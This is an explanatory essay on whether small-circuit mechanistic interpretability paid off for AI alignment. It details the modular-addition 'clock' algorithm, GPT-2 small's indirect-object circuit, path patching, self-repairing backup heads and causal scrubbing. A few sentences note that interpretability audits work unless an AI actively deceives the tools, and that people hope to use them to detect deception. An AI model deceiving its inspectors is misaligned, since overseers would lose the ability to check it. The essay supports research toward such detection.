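# Did small-circuit interpretability research pay off for AI alignment?

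## What the small-circuit program was, and what would count as paying off

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to find out what procedure the network carries out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A neural network has no original source code, because training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights.

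Such a skill is obviously useful for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A system may behave well in tests because its aims are good or because training has taught it to pass them, and its outputs can look the same either way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) say the field differs from other interpretability research in its ambition to reverse-engineer networks comprehensively and its strong motivation from AI safety.

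From 2022, many interpretability researchers picked one narrow behaviour of a small model and tried to explain it component by component. In their course notes, *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) date the change to that year. They write that earlier work mostly examined particular features or neurons, while the new studies followed a whole task from input to output. These new studies, mainly from 2022 to 2024, make up the small-circuit program. Whether it helped alignment depends a good deal on what counts as help.

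### Transformers, logits and circuits

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind most modern language models. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

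$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them, and Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study these two computations separately. Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs add up. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

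After a language model's last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary" rather than "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

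The approach depends on the residual stream being a sum. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) point out in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that the final residual stream is the sum of 156 contributions (144 heads and 12 MLPs) and the original token vector. Researchers can estimate how much each contribution favours the right answer, but only approximately, because the sum is rescaled at the end. Components also act indirectly by changing the input to later components, so researchers usually start at the logits and trace the influences backwards.

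That search produces a circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test whether a circuit was responsible, they replaced the output of everything outside it with an average (mean ablation) and measured how much of the logit difference survived. They call this comparison between the circuit and the full model faithfulness. Their IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads, kept 87% of the logit difference.

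This notion of a circuit is coarser than the original one. The earliest circuits work, on image models, used features as nodes. A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as "pet" for the token "dog". Later studies mostly used whole heads and MLPs, which are easy to identify in the architecture but can each have several functions. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a description of how it responds to cats is incomplete.

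Restricting the inputs avoids this problem, at least for a while. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and computed the averages for their ablations on sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names filled in. The averaging preserves whatever stays constant across those sentences, including the grammar and the fact that a name comes next. The circuit therefore has to explain only the choice between two names, which is a much smaller question than how GPT-2 small works. Components that matter only for French or computer code can be ignored, and a polysemantic head will often perform only one of its functions. But researchers risk giving a component a name that describes its behavior only on the templates.

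### The studies in order

The first result appeared in a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), on 15 August 2022. It described a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The full paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), followed in January 2023, so citations tend to place the work after IOI although it came first. The main model had a single layer and added numbers modulo 113, which gave only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to run all of them. The researchers found that the model turned numbers into angles and added them by rotation. They wanted this explanation partly to understand grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones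 right.

IOI came out in November 2022, from a team mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Unlike the modular addition model, GPT-2 small had not been trained specifically for the task but had picked up the behaviour from ordinary text. The team said that, to its knowledge, this was the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model.

In early 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. They believed they had found most of the core mechanism, but their circuit recovered at most about half of the model's performance.

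In May 2023 Hanna and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They used one template, filled with 120 nouns and a range of years. When only the circuit's paths received the real inputs, the model kept 89.5% of the gap in probability between valid and invalid years. MLPs were central to this circuit, whereas the IOI team had focused on attention heads and left MLPs largely unexamined.

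The last of the five, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, October 2023), reversed the usual design by starting with a single head of GPT-2 small and examining what it does on web text in general. The IOI study had already identified this head, number 7 in layer 10, as one of two that lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues had guessed that such heads hedge the model's predictions. On broader text, the head's behavior was more specific: when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, such as "love" to complete "All's fair in love and", the head lowers that word's score. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It is the program's best example of broader text correcting a vague impression formed on a narrow task, but it covers one head out of 144.

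The percentages in these papers measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank the studies by them. The 87% is a share of a logit difference, the 89.5% a share of a probability gap, and the 76.9% a share of one head's influence on the whole output distribution.

The program also involved few people. Variengien worked on IOI and greater-than, Conmy on IOI and copy suppression, Steinhardt on IOI and modular addition, and Nanda on modular addition and copy suppression.

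### What people hoped for

The hope behind the small-circuit studies predates them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, November 2019) describes the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-wrote the transformer framework paper at Anthropic. Hubinger stresses that the account is his own interpretation. Olah put auditing first. Before releasing a system, its developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the system and try again. He also hoped that understanding models would let people design them deliberately and, during training, correct their reasoning as well as their answers. He pictured success as a kind of reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that was faithful to it and that a person could read, though the code might be as large as the Linux kernel.

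According to Hubinger, the audit helps a good deal as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, but many people came to want the tools for detecting deception.

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and planned to work up from there. They hoped the approach might one day make it possible to anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. Wang and colleagues compared their narrow case to a model organism in biology, where studying one species leads to discoveries about others. They took their result as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible.

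In a February 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, by then the best-known advocate of the program, described its goal as a sliding scale. A modest success would let many people spend two years looking for misalignment in a single system, which he called "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". A greater success would let researchers form a reasonable idea within a day of whether a model is deceptive. A still greater one would provide automated checks that other alignment researchers could run on their own techniques.

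It is doubtful how far findings from small models apply to large ones. Rai and colleagues discuss this as universality, the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. Without it, researchers can't carry findings over from a toy model and have to interpret every model and task afresh. Asked about this on AXRP, Nanda said he was confused about it too and that there was not much data. His main evidence was the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. He and his colleagues had found it in two-layer models and then in every transformer they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters, so this finding did transfer, though the operation is very simple.

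Detecting deception requires more than transfer. The IOI team could write any number of sentences with a known right answer, and matched sentences without the clue. An auditor looking for a kind of deception that nobody has yet observed has no such pairs to compare.

### Four kinds of return, and what they cost

The clearest payoff would be direct use in safety work, where a circuit study helps someone find, fix or rule out a dangerous behaviour more easily than they could have without it. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that trip up GPT-2 small. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, and the share of cases in which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. A control sentence repeating the original name had no such effect. The circuit was enough to predict a failure, but a mistaken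 name in GPT-2 small is not a safety problem, and the team conceded that people could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

A study can also pay off by leaving behind methods that other people use, and these can stay useful even if the study's own explanation turns out to be wrong. To find their circuit, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates a component's direct effect by swapping in its output from a different input along chosen connections only. Hanna and colleagues used the technique six months later on a different task. Shared software such as the TransformerLens library counts too.

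Evidence about whether people can understand networks at all also counts as a payoff, even when it is discouraging. When the IOI team removed all three of the heads that copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. McDougall and colleagues conclude more generally that removing a component can be an unreliable way to measure its importance. It is far better to learn this on a small model and one sentence pattern than during a safety audit. Failure on a larger scale could be even more valuable. If careful work on the easiest cases keeps leaving gaps, laboratories and funders have reason to consider complete explanations of large models less likely and to spend their money elsewhere. Such a failure counts only if it reveals something about networks, not just about one team's tools, and if somebody changes course because of it.

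Another kind of benefit is the researchers who learned the trade on a small circuit, and the courses, teams and jobs that grew up around the work. Yao and Prakash's notes are a small example. They teach IOI and point students to a notebook where they can investigate the circuit themselves. How much this helps alignment depends on what those people go on to do.

These benefits have to be weighed against the other alignment work researchers could have done in the months they spent studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Without some view of what that work would have achieved, we can't tell whether the program was a net benefit. The research could also do direct harm. On AXRP, Nanda said his strongest guess for how his work could be net negative was that it would help people build more capable AI, though he worried less about studies of specific circuits in small models.

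The same study can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. The modular addition work did well as evidence and for recruitment, but Nanda, its author, claimed very little direct use for it. In a later self-review of the grokking post, he says its main impact was as proof that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all, and calls it a major win for building the field. He also thinks people are too interested in the particular algorithm, and finds it plausible that, at the margin, less alignment effort should go into mechanistic interpretability. When a commenter called the post some of the most significant alignment work of recent years, he thanked them but said he would not personally count it as significant alignment work.

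Nanda says he picked, half by accident, a problem where interpretation was unusually easy, with a small model and a clean algorithmic task. The result shows that some networks contain an algorithm people can recover, but it is much weaker evidence about how many do.

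## Two explanations in detail: modular addition and indirect objects

The modular addition model reads three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and produces a logit for each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. It has a single layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of $a$ and $b$. They left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary language models that makes the computation harder to work out exactly. The model grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Memorised answers would not have covered the unseen pairs, so the weights had to contain a general method of adding.

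### Adding by rotation

On a dial whose hand turns through $k/113$ of a full circle for each step of one, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding $b$ turns the hand through a further $w_k b$. Wrapping round at 113 needs no extra work, because 113 steps always bring the hand back to where it began. The main model in effect has five such dials, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, values that Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

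The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP combine them using two identities from school trigonometry, in which $\theta$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\phi$ for $w_k b$:

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

Since $\theta+\phi$ is $w_k(a+b)$, this gives the position of the sum on each dial. The output weights then compare that position with the position of every candidate answer $c$, using a third identity:

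$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given $c$, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers, so a single matrix can carry out this step. The same matrix adds up the results across frequencies, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. All the terms reach this maximum when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

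If $a = 100$ and $b = 50$, the sum is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. On the dial for $k = 14$, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn (140.2°) and 50 sits at 22/113 of a turn (70.1°). The first identity gives $(-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) = -0.864$, which is the cosine of 210.3°, or 66/113 of a turn. The number 37 sits at the same place, because 14 × 37 = 518, which is four full turns of 113 steps plus 66 steps.

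One dial would be enough in principle, but it separates some wrong answers very poorly. The candidate 29 is eight below the right answer, and eight steps on the $k = 14$ dial come to 112/113 of a turn, almost back to the start. The other frequencies pull such answers down. With equal weights for simplicity (the trained model's weights differ somewhat), the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones are:

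| Frequency $k$ | $c = 37$ (right) | $c = 29$ | $c = 21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The first two identities need products of sines and cosines, which a layer that only adds weighted inputs can't compute. An attention head can, because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and here both depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads form products this way, at one frequency each. The other two mainly enlarge the sines and cosines that the embedding supplies. Many of the products also appear in the MLP. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

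Nanda and colleagues named the procedure Fourier multiplication. Later papers, including *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), call it the Clock. The 2025 paper also notes that other training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms.

### The evidence in the weights

The first clue was that nearly everything inside the model rose and fell in waves as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and for a list of 113 numbers, those waves can have up to 56 different frequencies. The embedding had noticeable weight at only six of these frequencies, and later parts of the model made significant use of five of those.

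Next the researchers multiplied out the matrices that lead from the neurons to the logits. If the network used the proposed algorithm, this combined matrix should consist almost entirely of a sine wave and a cosine wave for each key frequency, ten directions in all. The part outside those directions was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the predicted sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. The full formula for the logits explained 95% of their variation.

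A formula can fit a model's activity well even if the model doesn't depend on what the formula describes, so the researchers also ran ablations. They measured loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability. The intact model's loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.73).

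The 70% cut is the most persuasive of these results. In most circuit studies, removing the part of the model that the explanation leaves out lowers performance. Here that part was slightly harmful. Replacing the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

The explanation had a few gaps. About 15% of the neurons did not fit the single-frequency formula well. The analysis also ignores a connection that carries information around the MLP. Removing that connection raised the loss three- to fourfold, though the model still got every answer right. In the self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says that he and his colleagues did not fully understand some details of even this model. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, nonetheless describes the algorithm for addition as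 fully reverse-engineered.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other models. Four more training runs with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed from run to run. The researchers also found the algorithm in two-layer models and with other prime moduli. They conclude that every model that generalised after training with weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, used some version of it. The formula fitted some models less well. It explained only 64% of the variation in the logits for one model trained on 80% of the pairs, and 71% to 74% for models trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

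### What the algorithm revealed about grokking

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could use two measurements to find when the algorithm had appeared during training. Restricted loss is the model's loss when its logits keep only the key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the model's loss on its training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. If the model has only memorised those pairs, removing a few frequencies should do little damage, so a rise in excluded loss means that the model has come to depend on rotation.

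For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the rotation algorithm was forming alongside the memorised answers. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only after that, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. This seemingly sudden jump was the last stage of a gradual change. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the models did not grok at all.

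This made the explanation useful outside interpretability, because people had been puzzling over grokking for unrelated reasons. It would also help with safety if researchers could watch a dangerous ability form before it showed in a model's behaviour. But both measurements use the key frequencies of the finished model, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. They also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measurements are specific to small networks on this one task.

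### How GPT-2 small picks out "Mary"

The explanation in the IOI study is a set of attention heads that pass information between words. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that would solve the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to know which heads carry out each step. They number heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

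The first step in completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is to detect that "John" is repeated. Duplicate token heads do this directly. At the second "John", they attend to the first one, meaning they draw most heavily on it, and output its position.

A second route to the same information takes two steps. Previous token heads act at the word after the first "John", which is "and", and record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", induction heads use that record to attend to "and". In ordinary repeated text, an induction head would then predict "and" as the next word. In this circuit, later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues had not expected to find induction heads in this role, and they did not work out how the pointer is computed.

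The rest happens at the final word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here "John") attend to the second "John" and use the information stored there to make later heads attend less to that name. These later heads, called name mover heads, copy the names they attend to into the output. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they attend mostly to "Mary".

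Two other classes of head complicate this explanation. Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower the name's score. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but they copy the name to the output if the name mover heads are missing.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
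| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

That makes 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues give the number as 28 in the abstract still posted on the NeurIPS and ICLR conference sites, but in the current version of the paper they give it as 26 and list every head. The count is also 26 in a demonstration notebook for the TransformerLens software library.

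### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads in roughly the reverse order, starting from the logits. At each stage they asked which earlier heads directly affected the parts they had already identified. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate direct effects, because changing one head also changes every later head that uses its output. Path patching blocks the indirect effects that pass through other heads.

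Suppose the question is whether head $h$ directly affects some receiver, such as the logits or the input to a later head. The method runs the model four times:

1. Run the model on a sentence with three unrelated names in place of John and Mary, and save every activation.
2. Do the same with the original sentence.
3. Run the original sentence again with $h$ set to its value from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would now get.
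4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the logit difference drops in the last run, the direct path from $h$ to the receiver was helping the model predict "Mary". The MLPs are not frozen in the third run, so a "direct" path may pass through them but not through other heads. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

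With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. To find out what the first three did, the team checked where they attended and what they would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the team called them name movers. A reversed version of the test showed that the other two heads made the name they attended to less likely.

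Next the team made the name movers' queries the receiver. A head's query is the vector that determines what it looks for. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads, stood out. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to "John". The team then repeated the search on these heads' inputs and found the duplicate token and induction heads, and traced the induction heads' inputs back to the previous token heads.

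The team then separated two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads' output: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. They replaced the output with output from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had its first two names swapped, so that the position information was wrong but the name was right, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model on average favoured "John". When both were wrong it fell to −3.16. The results roughly fit a simple sum,

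$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is the same for the name itself, or 0 if the name is an unrelated one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. I would not have guessed this from the three-part procedure, which says nothing about position, and it is the kind of detail that only an intervention on the model could reveal.

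Several of these roles also showed up outside the IOI sentences. On random sequences of tokens repeated twice, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. Head 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate token head on these sequences, and Wang and colleagues call it and induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy". They say they skipped some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. The modular addition study explains its network down to individual matrices and formulas, while the IOI study mostly shows which heads pass what information to which others and does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

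The MLPs are a larger gap in the explanation. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model fail, with a logit difference of −1.1. The team left every MLP running when it tested the circuit, so it never tested the 26 heads on their own.

### Backup heads and negative heads

The team discovered the backup heads when it removed all three name movers to check whether it had missed any, and performance barely fell. It ran path patching again without the name movers and found that other heads were now writing the name. It kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class, a cut-off it calls arbitrary.

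Before the ablation, these eight heads behaved in different ways. Four acted much like weak name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one attended to the second. So the term "backup name mover" describes what the heads do after an ablation more than what they ordinarily do.

Part of the compensation came from the negative heads, which lowered the right name's score less once the name movers were gone. McDougall and colleagues later traced this to copy suppression, because removing the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress. When they replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, those heads attended about equally to both names instead of singling out "Mary".

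Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn to compensate because dropout trains them to cope with missing parts. Dropout can't be the full explanation, since *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without it. Compensation also occurs outside the IOI sentences. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models of several families and sizes on ordinary training text. Later components again compensated, but the repair was incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

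### An average that hid the important heads

An early mistake by the IOI team made important heads appear to have no effect for a different reason. The team first computed the averages for its ablations over other IOI sentences built from the same template. Every one of those sentences repeats a name, so the averages obscured which name was repeated but preserved the fact that one was.

That fact is much of what the duplicate token and induction heads supply. Replacing their output with this average therefore had little effect, so the heads appeared to contribute almost nothing. The team fixed the problem by averaging over the sentences with three unrelated names instead, in which no name repeats. With the new averages, removing the three duplicate token heads from the circuit left a logit difference of just 0.60.

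The first result would not have looked wrong, because the code ran and the numbers were plausible. The team could see the problem only by working out what information its replacement values still contained. This is fairly easy with IOI sentences because the researchers wrote the templates themselves.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when the team replaces every head outside $C$ with its average. The first criterion, faithfulness, asks that

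$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

be small. The gap was 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56. This is where the figure of 87% comes from.

Faithfulness can miss half of a mechanism. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. The second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch this. For every set of heads $K$ within the circuit, it asks that

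$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$ and $M \setminus K$ is the full model without $K$. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. In the imaginary case, removing the one circuit that the researcher found leaves nothing of $C$, while the full model carries on working.

There are far too many sets $K$ to try them all, so the team tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. It then ran a greedy search, which adds one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from different classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

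The third criterion, minimality, asks whether every head $v$ in the circuit belongs there. For each one there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, so that removing $v$ matters once $K$ has gone. All 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but some only just did. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, taking out 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was from 0.45 to 0.41.

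The team also scored a simpler 13-head circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three fuzzy ones. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that measure alone it was better than the full circuit. The full circuit did better when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but both did about equally badly under the greedy search. People usually quote the paper's 87% figure, which is a weaker measure of the explanation's quality than the completeness results.

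### Sentences designed to fool the model

Short distractor sentences such as "Mary had a good day", placed before the final clause, raised GPT-2 small's error rate to 23.4% and cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64.

Wang and colleagues don't fully understand how the model handles these prompts. In the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the original templates. The model still prefers the right name about three times in four, even though a procedure that discards every repeated name would have none left to output.

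## Did the explanations hold up when tested harder?

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score does not test most of their claims about the heads inside the circuit. The test leaves those heads running as usual, so a circuit could score well even if its S-inhibition heads used quite different information from what the explanation describes.

Researchers at Redwood Research, partly inspired by the IOI work, wanted to test a whole explanation at once. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al.) describes their method.

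### How causal scrubbing works

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram. Each node stands for part of the network and has a meaning that a person can work out from the input. If two inputs give a node the same meaning, they are interchangeable at that node under the explanation, so overwriting the node's activation on one input with its activation on the other should hardly affect performance. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every replacement the explanation permits.

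In Chan and colleagues' toy example, an input consists of three numbers and a label, such as (5, 6, 7, true). The network has three parts, A, B and C, that feed into a fourth, D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number don't matter.

The first number is above 3 in both that input and (8, 0, 4, true), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. The same is true of D, since each input has at least one number above 3. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

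The full test works backwards from the output. With some made-up inputs, one run could go like this:

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7, true), and keep its label for scoring.
2. For D, pick a random input on which at least one of the first two numbers is also above 3, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, say (4, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees with it on whether the second number is above 3, say (1, 2, 9).
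4. Give A the 4 and B the 2. Fill in everything else that A and B read, and everything that C reads, from random inputs.
5. Run D on the results and compare the output with the label from step 1.

A and B now receive a 4 and a 2 instead of the original 5 and 6. This changes B's answer from yes to no. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "true", because one number above 3 is enough.

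Repeating this many times gives an average loss for the scrubbed network. The team converts it to a percentage of loss recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact network's loss, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when the researchers shuffle the labels so that its outputs are unrelated to the correct answers. An explanation that preserves all the performance scores 100%. Scores can fall below zero or exceed 100%, and the team warns against reading them as literal fractions.

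The method is a form of resampling ablation because all the replacement values come from real inputs. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can put the network into a state it doesn't normally enter, and performance may then fall for reasons unrelated to the missing information. A value taken from another input is typical for that component but carries no information about the current input.

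A good score does not prove that an explanation is correct. If the feature it names nearly always occurs together with the one the network actually uses, random swaps will seldom separate the two.

### Brackets and induction heads

The team tried the method on a small transformer that classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier analysis had suggested that the network checked whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and whether any final stretch of the string had more opening brackets than closing ones, which can't happen in a balanced string. The complete hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. Chan and colleagues concluded that the high-level account held up well, but that some details of how the network represents information did not.

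Small errors in a hypothesis can greatly lower its score on this test. Testing one part of the hypothesis required a separate random input for each position in the string. A stray sign of imbalance at any one position could make the network answer "unbalanced", so a description that was nearly right at every position could still score poorly. That part scored 77% when tested without the other detailed claims.

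The same experiment showed that a score can rise for bad reasons. The team made the hypothesis more specific by dividing the information at each position into several pieces and sampling each separately. The score rose to 84% because mixing pieces from different strings diluted some information that the hypothesis had wrongly left out. The researchers did not believe they understood the network any better. They suggested letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps, so that an explanation would be tested against the most damaging ones.

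The results for induction heads were more surprising to anyone who knew only the standard account. On that account, if "Dursley" (split into "D", "urs" and "ley") appears early in a text, a previous token head marks "ley" as following "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head finds that mark and copies "ley" to the output.

In this account, the induction head matches its query against the keys at earlier positions and copies the values from the positions that match. Its queries and values should depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys only on the previous token head.

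The team tested these claims on two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The percentages in the table are shares of that 0.053 difference, first for each claim separately and then for all three together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
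|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allow for the average attention of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as reading only the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
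| Also allow some exceptions in the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 91% result comes from a vaguer hypothesis than the 89% result, one that leaves the four heads alone without specifying what they do. The exceptions in the last row are cases where the previous token head behaves unusually, such as after "a", "an" or certain quotation marks.

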